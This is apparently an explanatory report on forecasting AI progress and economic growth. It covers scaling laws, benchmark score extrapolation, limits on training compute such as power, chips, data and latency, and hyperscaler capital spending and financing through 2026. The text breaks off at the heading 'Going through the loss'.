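# Will AI benchmark trends continue, and can a jump in economic growth be forecast?

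## What is being extrapolated when people forecast AI progress?

Forecasting AI means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future and how that will change the economy. Most quantitative forecasts extend a curve that has been regular for some years. Some of these curves show how AI models' scores on standard tests change over time or as the computing power behind the models grows. Others show the economic output of a country or the world over time. The boldest forecasts combine the two. Their reasoning is that models have improved quickly and will keep improving, so they will take over more and more of the work people now do, and economic growth will jump from about 2 percent a year, the usual rate in rich countries, to 10 percent or even 50.

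Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions on an enormous amount of text. The loss is the model's average error in these predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

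### From money to output

The inference from AI spending to economic growth has five steps. Spending buys compute, in the form of chips, data centres and electricity. More compute lowers a model's loss, and lower loss raises its benchmark scores. Models with better scores do more useful work, which raises economic output. Higher output can then pay for more compute.

A steady trend in one link does not guarantee a steady trend in the next, because the rate at which one converts into the other can change. The first link already shows this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in its running data collection *AI scaling* that Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That spending has grown about fourfold a year, while the computing power of the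 AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both trends look steady, but they cannot both continue indefinitely, because one buyer cannot keep growing faster than the whole market.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) tries to write the whole chain down as equations, in a simulation with three modules. The first turns investment in chips, chip factories and research into effective compute, which is raw compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms. The second maps effective compute to the share of labour tasks that AI can perform, and to the number of "digital workers" available for each task. The third feeds this labour into a standard model of economic growth, where part of the output returns as new investment. GATE goes straight from effective compute to automated tasks, with no benchmark in between. Epoch AI says it left out the supply and quality of training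 data, the appearance of new kinds of task, and productivity growth from anything other than AI. The simulation converts an investment path into an output path, but it relies on a guess about how much compute full automation requires. Users can change this guess, which needs evidence from outside the simulation.

### Scaling laws

The link from compute to loss has the most exact mathematics. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. The simplest version is

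L = E + A/C^a

where L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other term, A/C^a, is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks.

If a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 11 percent, so a hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about 21 percent. Halving the reducible loss requires 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

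The value 0.05 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a smooth power of compute, data or model size, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formula has no E. They saw no bend in the curve at the upper end of their data, though they noted that it must flatten before reaching zero. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added E in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They interpreted E as the entropy of the data, or its built-in unpredictability, and the reducible part of the loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They could estimate E well for small images but not yet for language.

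Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied a floor for language. They trained over 400 models and split the reducible loss in two:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fitted value of E was 1.69. They also found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher and about four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks for the same compute. A scaling law therefore describes a particular way of training, and a better way can shift the whole curve.

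This formula converts back to the simpler one. Compute is roughly 6ND, and if a developer chooses N and D to minimize loss for a given amount of compute, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate, with exponent (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent instead of 11 percent.

Much of the gap between 0.05 and 0.15 comes from how the floor, E, is treated. Kaplan and colleagues treated the entire loss as reducible, while Hoffmann and colleagues applied their steeper exponent only to the part above E. The size of that part depends on constants that are hard to estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They traced errors in the original fit to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early, and arrived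 at E = 1.82 with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Their fit puts Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part to about 0.10 and the total loss by less than 3 percent. At a total loss near 2.5, however, the refitted curve is about as steep as a pure power law with exponent 0.05, so the two formulas can look alike over a measured range and still diverge beyond it.

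Forecasts of loss have nonetheless done well where one team controls the whole training method. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law plus a constant to runs with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and predicting GPT-4's final loss closely. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, registered a forecast before its largest run finished. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2 percent of its final loss, according to marin-community's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and finds that it describes the original runs well but predicts larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widens. This may be because OpenAI and Marin each scaled up one tuned recipe, whereas the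 general formula has to fit both good and bad combinations of model size and data.

Customers pay for what a model can do, which is harder to predict than its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 benchmark tasks, although *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy does follow training compute predictably. A small drop in loss can also come with a large improvement in what a model is good for. When Henighan and colleagues adapted their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even where the original loss had almost stopped falling.

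### Three shapes of curve

A power law, an exponential and an S-curve can look alike over a short stretch, and they lead to very different places.

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Reducible loss, the part of the loss above a floor that more compute cannot remove, follows a power law as compute grows. Researchers usually plot it on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten and a power law becomes a straight line. This can make the trend look more impressive than it is. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in the compute chart of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss falls only from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. It also argues that scaling looks even worse in the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, because their curve bends away from a straight line. That seems too harsh, since a floor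 alone would produce such a bend, and above the floor the loss falls faster than Kaplan's exponent implies.

Training compute has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor every year. Forethought cites estimates that it was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these make effective compute grow twelvefold a year.

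When compute grows exponentially and the reducible loss follows a power law in compute, the loss falls exponentially over time. If compute grows fourfold a year and the exponent a is 0.15, the reducible loss falls by about 19 percent a year. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, the loss would fall by only 10 percent a year. The scaling law would still hold, but a forecast that extended the earlier yearly trend would be wrong. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that compute in the formula is an abstract quantity of work, so the practical burden also depends on how efficiently real machines do that work. Progress over time can be fast even when progress per dollar is poor, as long as spending or efficiency keeps multiplying.

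The S-curve is the natural shape for a percentage score, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. A common version is the logistic curve,

s = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction, x is time or the logarithm of compute, m is the point at which the score reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fit a curve of this family to the best scores attainable at each level of training compute.

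Suppose that a model family moves along such a curve at a constant pace and scores 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 percent in five successive years. Someone who sees only the first two scores may assume exponential growth and expect 100 percent in year three. After year four, extending the last two gains of 40 points in a straight line gives an impossible 130 percent for year five. After year five, progress seems to have stopped, even though the underlying pace never changed. The slow start can be as misleading as the slow finish. Marin's model card notes that below about 10^21 FLOP, its models' benchmark scores stay near chance while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

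### The arithmetic of growth

Economists normally describe the path of economic output, which has no ceiling of 100 percent, by its yearly growth rate. Output that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + g) years and multiplies by (1 + g)^10 in ten years. The table includes 30 percent because writers on this subject commonly reserve the term "explosive growth" for world output growing faster than that.

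| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 58 |

At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would double in about 35 years, while at 50 percent it would double in less than two. After a decade, the economy would be more than twenty times as large under the 50 percent forecast as under the 10 percent forecast.

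A forecast of very fast growth does not necessarily predict a change in trend. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing by about 150 percent a year, far faster than any row of the table, and a forecast that it will do so again next year assumes only that the trend continues. A forecast that a rich economy's growth will rise from 2 percent a year to 10 percent assumes that the growth rate itself will change, even though 10 percent is much lower than 150. Growth in rich countries has stayed near 2 percent a year since the 19th century, so a statistical model fitted to that record will forecast about 2 percent for next year whatever is happening in AI. Evidence for a jump has to come from outside that record, either from older changes in growth or from an explanation of how AI would cause one.

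An economy's growth rate can rise even if each of its parts keeps growing at a constant rate. For example, if AI services make up 1 percent of output and double every year while everything else grows at 2 percent, total output grows by 3 percent in the first year, about 6 percent in the third and nearly 15 percent in the fifth. This assumes that AI output can keep doubling even when it makes up more than a fifth of the economy, as it does by the fifth year. It might not, because buyers might value each further unit of AI output less, or work that still needs people might hold back the rest. GATE includes bottlenecks in production and the cost of building physical capital quickly. A forecaster who leaves these out will almost automatically predict a jump in growth.

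## Can money, chips and power keep training growing for another decade?

The compute behind the leading AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Ten more years at that pace would multiply it by about a million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth mainly to larger supercomputers. By 2025 the biggest held more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. The growth can therefore continue only while developers find the money, chips and electricity for even larger ones.

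### Four physical limits on a training run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether fourfold annual growth in training compute could last until 2030. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4. Few technologies have grown so fast. Mobile phone adoption peaked at about twofold a year, and human genome sequencing at 3.3-fold. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and latency would each allow. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain 10 to 40 percent of the available chips or data-centre power.

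| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across a network of sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With cooling and supporting equipment, these chips needed about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

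Epoch AI thought a single site could obtain 1 to 5 gigawatts, so a developer would probably have to spread the training run over several sites. The distance between them is not much of an obstacle, because they need to exchange results only once per batch of data. The power supply looked sufficient, though not by much. If US data-centre capacity grew from 40 to 90 gigawatts and other uses took 60, AI would have about 30. A company that had a third of that and used 80 percent of its share for one run would have 8 gigawatts for the run.

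The same run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If no developer could get more than a fifth of world supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Chipmakers had plenty of factory capacity for processors but were short of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Epoch AI expected production to grow between 30 and 100 percent a year, and its central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for training.

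A common rule for training data, drawn from Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough at that ratio for a model with 25 trillion parameters. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run would take 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP, a little short of the target. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, and developers can also train on the same data more than once.

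Latency is the unavoidable delay as signals pass through hardware. A model has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Larger models have more layers, which makes each batch slower, and they need more data, which means more batches. Epoch AI assumed that layers grow as the cube root of the parameter count N and that data grows in proportion to N. Training time then grows as N^(4/3), while compute grows as N^2. Under these assumptions, halving the delay per layer would allow a run about 2.8 times as large in the same time. Even the low estimate of the largest run that latency allows is 15 times the 2030 target.

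Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible, and that power would limit the size of runs first, followed by chips. It did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for such a run.

The case is much weaker for a full decade. Another six years of fourfold annual growth would lead to 8 × 10^32 FLOP in 2036, above the top of every range in the table. Those ranges would also rise after 2030, but so would the power needed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the power demand of frontier AI will grow about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, demand would rise from 6 gigawatts in 2030 to more than 500 gigawatts in 2036, exceeding the 477 gigawatts that all US power plants produced on average in 2023.

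### What has happened since 2024

*AI in 2030* reached much the same conclusion as the earlier study. If the trends of the time continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The report found no single compelling reason why growth should stop before then. The most likely causes of a departure from these trends, according to the report, were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, or AI taking over much of AI research.

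Chip production has run ahead of the 2024 projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027, about three years earlier than the 2024 study required.

Power has kept up too. Epoch AI lists the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle as having 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and capital costs of $35 billion. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the power record. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which do more computation per watt. If the power record kept doubling every ten months, a 1.1-gigawatt record would reach 5 gigawatts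 in under two years.

Growth in supply has nevertheless slowed from its peak. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth since then has been 2.5-fold a year, which means a doubling about every nine months. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Counting operations can also understate what new chips add. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. This helps companies that sell AI services, but it does not make training runs larger in the same proportion.

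Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times larger. Reaching that size would take 4.3 years at fourfold annual growth, until late 2029, or 6.5 years at 2.5-fold, until early 2032. Outsiders have little data on closed models after early 2025, so they cannot say with much confidence which path developers are on.

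### Training cannot keep outgrowing the chip supply

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, that run's share of world compute grows 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in five years.

*AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier training run used only about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI chip capacity while it was running, which initially left plenty of room for growth. A tenfold rise takes that share to about 26 percent, and at the same pace one run would need every AI chip in the world after about eight years. Growth would have to slow well before that, because several developers compete for chips and also need them to serve customers.

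The same arithmetic applies to whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five.

Developers could delay the squeeze by giving training more of their existing compute, but growing customer demand makes that harder. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen about 30 percent this year. Longer training runs would also help, but reports in 2025 suggested that frontier runs had settled at around two months. Developers have a reason not to extend them, because better chips and methods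 keep arriving during a run.

Once training has used up the spare share of chips, it can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would still multiply compute by about 100 over five years, compared with about 1,000 for fourfold growth. A forecast of AI in the early 2030s that extends the training trend could therefore overestimate compute by a factor of ten, even if growth in the chip supply never slows.

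### How much companies are spending

Four companies account for much of the construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their latest guidance for 2026 capital spending. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion, totaling $720 to $740 billion. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* cites a New York Times total of more than $720 billion, roughly three times what the four spent two years earlier. Most, but not all, of this spending is for AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud unit accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending.

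None of the four companies is quoted giving a total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce for nine American and Chinese companies. TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60 percent more in 2027. It had earlier expected an increase of 50 percent.

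Revenue is much smaller than capital spending, although it is growing faster. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.55 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. About half of that, $17 billion, came in the third quarter. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to a report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Together, the two leading developers earned $27 billion that quarter, while the four large companies spent over $210 billion on capital projects.

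Comparing these two numbers makes the gap look worse than it is, because the four companies have other customers and their equipment will last for years. Cloud companies sold $167.7 billion of infrastructure services in the third quarter, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-specific services made up a third of that, about $56 billion. Adding that figure to the developers' revenue would double-count what Anthropic and OpenAI paid for computing.

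Alphabet says about 65 percent of its technical investment goes to servers and networking equipment, which typically last six years, and the rest to data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the four companies spend $730 billion in those proportions and the buildings last 20 years on average, one year's spending adds about $92 billion to annual costs for the next six years. AI revenue could plausibly cover that. But if spending keeps rising, each year adds a larger cost on top of the earlier ones, so revenue must also keep rising quickly.

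### Ten years of spending growth

How long spending can grow depends partly on how large it is relative to the world economy. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts all AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output. The calculation below counts only the four large companies. It starts from their $730 billion midpoint, which is 0.6 percent of an assumed world output of $120 trillion in 2026, and assumes that world output grows 5 percent a year in current dollars.

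The table uses three growth rates for spending. The four large cloud companies have recently increased theirs by about 70 percent a year. Growth of 40 percent would take their total to about $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, and 20 percent would be a marked slowdown. The table also uses Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips provide about 30 percent more compute per dollar each year. It therefore multiplies the yearly growth factor for a company's spending by 1.3 to get the growth factor for the compute the company can buy.

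| Spending growth per year | First year at 1% of world output | First year at 5% | First year at 10% | Compute bought in 2036 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2030 | 2042 | 2047 | 85 |
| 40% | 2028 | 2034 | 2036 | 400 |
| 70% | 2028 | 2031 | 2032 | 2,800 |

The starting point has little effect on the dates. Starting from TrendForce's $957 billion makes them about a year earlier in the 40 percent case. The last column depends more on the hardware assumption. If chips doubled in performance per dollar every two years, as in Epoch AI's 2024 study, all the compute figures would be about 2.3 times as large.

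AI spending cannot grow 70 percent a year for the whole decade, because it would reach three-quarters of world output in 2036. Growth of 40 percent a year is possible for several years but becomes very hard to sustain towards the end, when AI spending would reach 10 percent of world output. Investment of every kind, from houses to factories, makes up roughly a quarter of world output, so AI would take about two-fifths of it. At 20 percent a year, AI spending would be 2.3 percent of world output in 2036, which seems affordable if the industry is profitable by that year. Yearly purchases of compute would still grow 85-fold by 2036.

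None of these paths comes near the millionfold increase that fourfold growth a year would require over the decade. If chips improve 30 percent a year, the industry would have to triple its spending every year to quadruple the compute it buys. Spending would pass 10 percent of world output in 2029 and all of it in 2031.

These calculations hold the growth of world output fixed, but the most optimistic argument is that AI will raise it. In the GATE simulation, the best investment path quickly reaches a double-digit percentage of world output. Epoch AI itself doubts GATE's result that investing $25 trillion immediately would be best. Unlike real investors, those in the simulation know what they will get for their money. A forecast that 10 percent of world output will go to AI by the mid-2030s therefore assumes much of the economic jump that the compute is supposed to cause.

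### Construction times

Epoch AI's own researchers have also argued that growth will slow sooner. Using figures from mid-2025, they estimate that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and putting it to use.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
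| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Greatly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so longer lead times mean longer waits between decisions. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with the accumulated delays it would take until about 2035.

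Parts of the power system are even slower to expand. According to the 2024 study, US transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, and new power plants were waiting around five years to connect to the grid. More money does little to shorten these delays. Epoch AI estimated that generating equipment and fuel for a large cluster would cost about 40 percent as much as its chips in 2030, so developers can afford the power if they can get it in time.

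Builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and gas and solar plants can go up in under two years. Companies have also signed contracts for huge sums before knowing the returns on their last project. Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*, which draws on Bloomberg, puts the future leases and purchases of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $3.2 trillion, though some of these contracts run for decades and some have nothing to do with AI.

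Spending has not yet shown the slowdown that the lead-time argument predicts. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, compared with the 2.2-fold growth in the original estimate. There have been some delays, and Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. But the longest lead times in the table apply at about $300 billion per developer, so the argument has not yet been tested at the spending level where it predicts the most delay.

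### Scarce text

Developers could run out of high-quality text before they run out of chips. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the text on the indexed web. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers divide it evenly between larger models and more data, training sets double each year and would match the indexed web in about five years. They had been growing faster, at 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate would match it in less than three and a half years. According to *AI in 2030*, developers could exhaust publicly available text before 2027.

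Developers can respond by using models to produce synthetic training data. This works best where a computer can check the result. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer can keep only those that pass the tests. The 2024 study estimated that producing good synthetic data for a new model might take about as much compute as training the model on it. That would double the total compute needed, which amounts to a delay of only six months when compute grows fourfold a year.

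The estimate was speculative, since nobody had then publicly shown the method working for the main training stage of a frontier model. Models that learn from too much of their own output can also get worse. Reasoning models released after the study make the optimistic case more convincing, because developers improve them by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. In mathematics and programming, it now looks as if a shortage of text will make training more expensive but won't stop it from growing. The shortage could be a greater problem in fields such as law or management, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as writing it.

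### Financing

Financing is the more immediate concern. The four large companies used to have plenty of money left after paying for their data centres out of profits. Their combined free cash flow, the money that remains after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The four companies can therefore no longer increase spending much by using spare cash.

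The large technology companies have begun to borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 and have a combined cash flow of about negative $163 billion. These companies are very profitable, so they can manage a shortfall of that size for one year. To sustain it for several years, they would need lenders to believe their revenue forecasts.

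Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to rise from $53 billion in 2026 to $636 billion in 2030, and that OpenAI, which expects $35 billion this year, is aiming for $446 billion. Both companies would have to grow almost 90 percent a year for four years. That is far slower than Anthropic's growth in 2026, but growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and few companies of any kind have as much revenue as these forecasts require. Goldman Sachs was also the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale. William Blair, a bank with no part in the sale, forecasts $414 billion for Anthropic in 2030.

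Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half of the spending falls before the end of 2030. The company's revenue in October was running at about $81 billion a year. Commitments like these make continued construction more likely over the next few years because suppliers can plan around them, but they also mean that a disappointing year at one developer could hurt many suppliers at once. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other suppliers are also investors, having agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares.

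The consensus among analysts is that hyperscalers' capital spending will level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion in every year after that to 2030. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). If the consensus is right, the amount of compute that companies buy each year would grow about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, almost entirely because of better chips. The total stock of compute would still grow quickly for a while, because each year's purchases would be large compared with what was already installed.

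This consensus deserves some weight, but forecasts for 2026 have been too low. In January, guidance and estimates for the four companies totaled about $640 billion, at least $80 billion below the current figure. Analysts also have little information about years for which companies have published no plans, so a flat forecast may reflect uncertainty more than a belief that growth will end.

### Slowing down by choice

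Developers might also decide, on their own or together, to hold back for safety reasons. Fitzgerald expects $1 trillion in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market, and *AI in 2030* lists changes in how society coordinates AI development among the main reasons trends might break.

A single pause would reduce training compute much less than a lasting agreement to grow more slowly. If compute grows fourfold a year, a two-month pause leaves it about 21 percent lower at every later date than it would have been, and the developer reaches each level two months late. The delay may be shorter if data centre construction continues during the pause, because the next run can use more chips. Slowing from fourfold to threefold growth for five years would leave compute at less than a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. This would also be harder to sustain, since any developer that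 did not slow down would gain on the others each year. A brief pause by one company is therefore weak evidence against the ten-year trend. A lasting agreement to limit chip purchases could change the trend more than any of the physical constraints.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms also improve training. Forethought cites twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, of which algorithmic progress contributes a factor of three. If algorithms kept improving at that rate while growth in compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year.

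But progress in methods might slow along with compute. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some ideas show their value only in large experiments. Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to make new methods harder to find. Many known methods are also scale-dependent, meaning they save little compute in a small training run and much more in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If runs stayed at the smaller size, developers would miss most of the benefit.

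Scale-dependence also makes past progress hard to measure. Davidson imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using newer methods, with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The company calculates that the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. But the larger run favored the new methods. If the company tries them with only 10^25 FLOP, it might find that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result. The gain at constant compute would then be 2.5 times, a quarter less than reported.

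Davidson asks whether AI that does AI research could improve itself rapidly with a fixed supply of chips, but the same correction applies if spending slows. If progress in methods fell by a quarter, from threefold to 2.25-fold a year, and growth in compute fell to 2.5-fold, effective compute would grow about 5.6-fold a year, which is less than half the twelvefold rate but still very fast.

Davidson thinks the true correction is probably small, because companies are likely to compare new methods with old ones every few months, when the size of their runs has changed little. This is a reasonable guess about companies' internal figures, but it applies less well to estimates that compare methods many years apart. Training runs may have grown a thousandfold over such a period, and much of a method's apparent gain may have come from that growth. Companies could settle this by testing each year's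 methods at the previous year's scale and publishing the results, as Davidson asks them to. Until they do, a forecast that assumes slower compute growth but an unchanged rate of algorithmic progress is probably too optimistic, and nobody outside the companies can measure well by how much.

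## How well can benchmark scores be predicted from computing power?

Even if training compute keeps growing, benchmark scores will be harder to forecast than loss. For a model with about ten times the compute of existing ones, the better methods have an average error of a few percentage points. They work only if the training method stays the same and the smaller models already score above chance. A few experiments have tested predictions at a hundred or a thousand times the compute, but a decade of growth would increase compute by much more than that.

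### Fitting scores directly to compute

The direct method uses a family of models that one developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. The forecaster runs them all on one benchmark, plots the scores against the logarithm of compute and fits an S-curve. The forecaster then extends the curve to a larger model's compute to predict that model's score.

This goes wrong easily when all the models score near zero, because very different S-curves start out almost identical. In the table below, one curve levels off at 100 percent and the other at 50. (A benchmark's real ceiling can be below 100 percent, for instance because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.)

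| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 48% |

The curves differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point at the second model, a gap too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect, and by more than 40 points at the last model.

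A formula with fewer adjustable numbers leaves less room for this kind of error. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a team at Apple uses

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. This is the scaling law for loss with −ln Q in place of the loss and no floor. It gives a lopsided S-curve. With α = 0.3, a model family that scores 1 percent would score 10 percent with ten times the compute, and then 31, 56 and 75 percent after further tenfold increases. On multiple-choice tests, the team first rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, guessing earns 25 percent, so a raw score of 40 percent becomes 20.

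### Going through the loss

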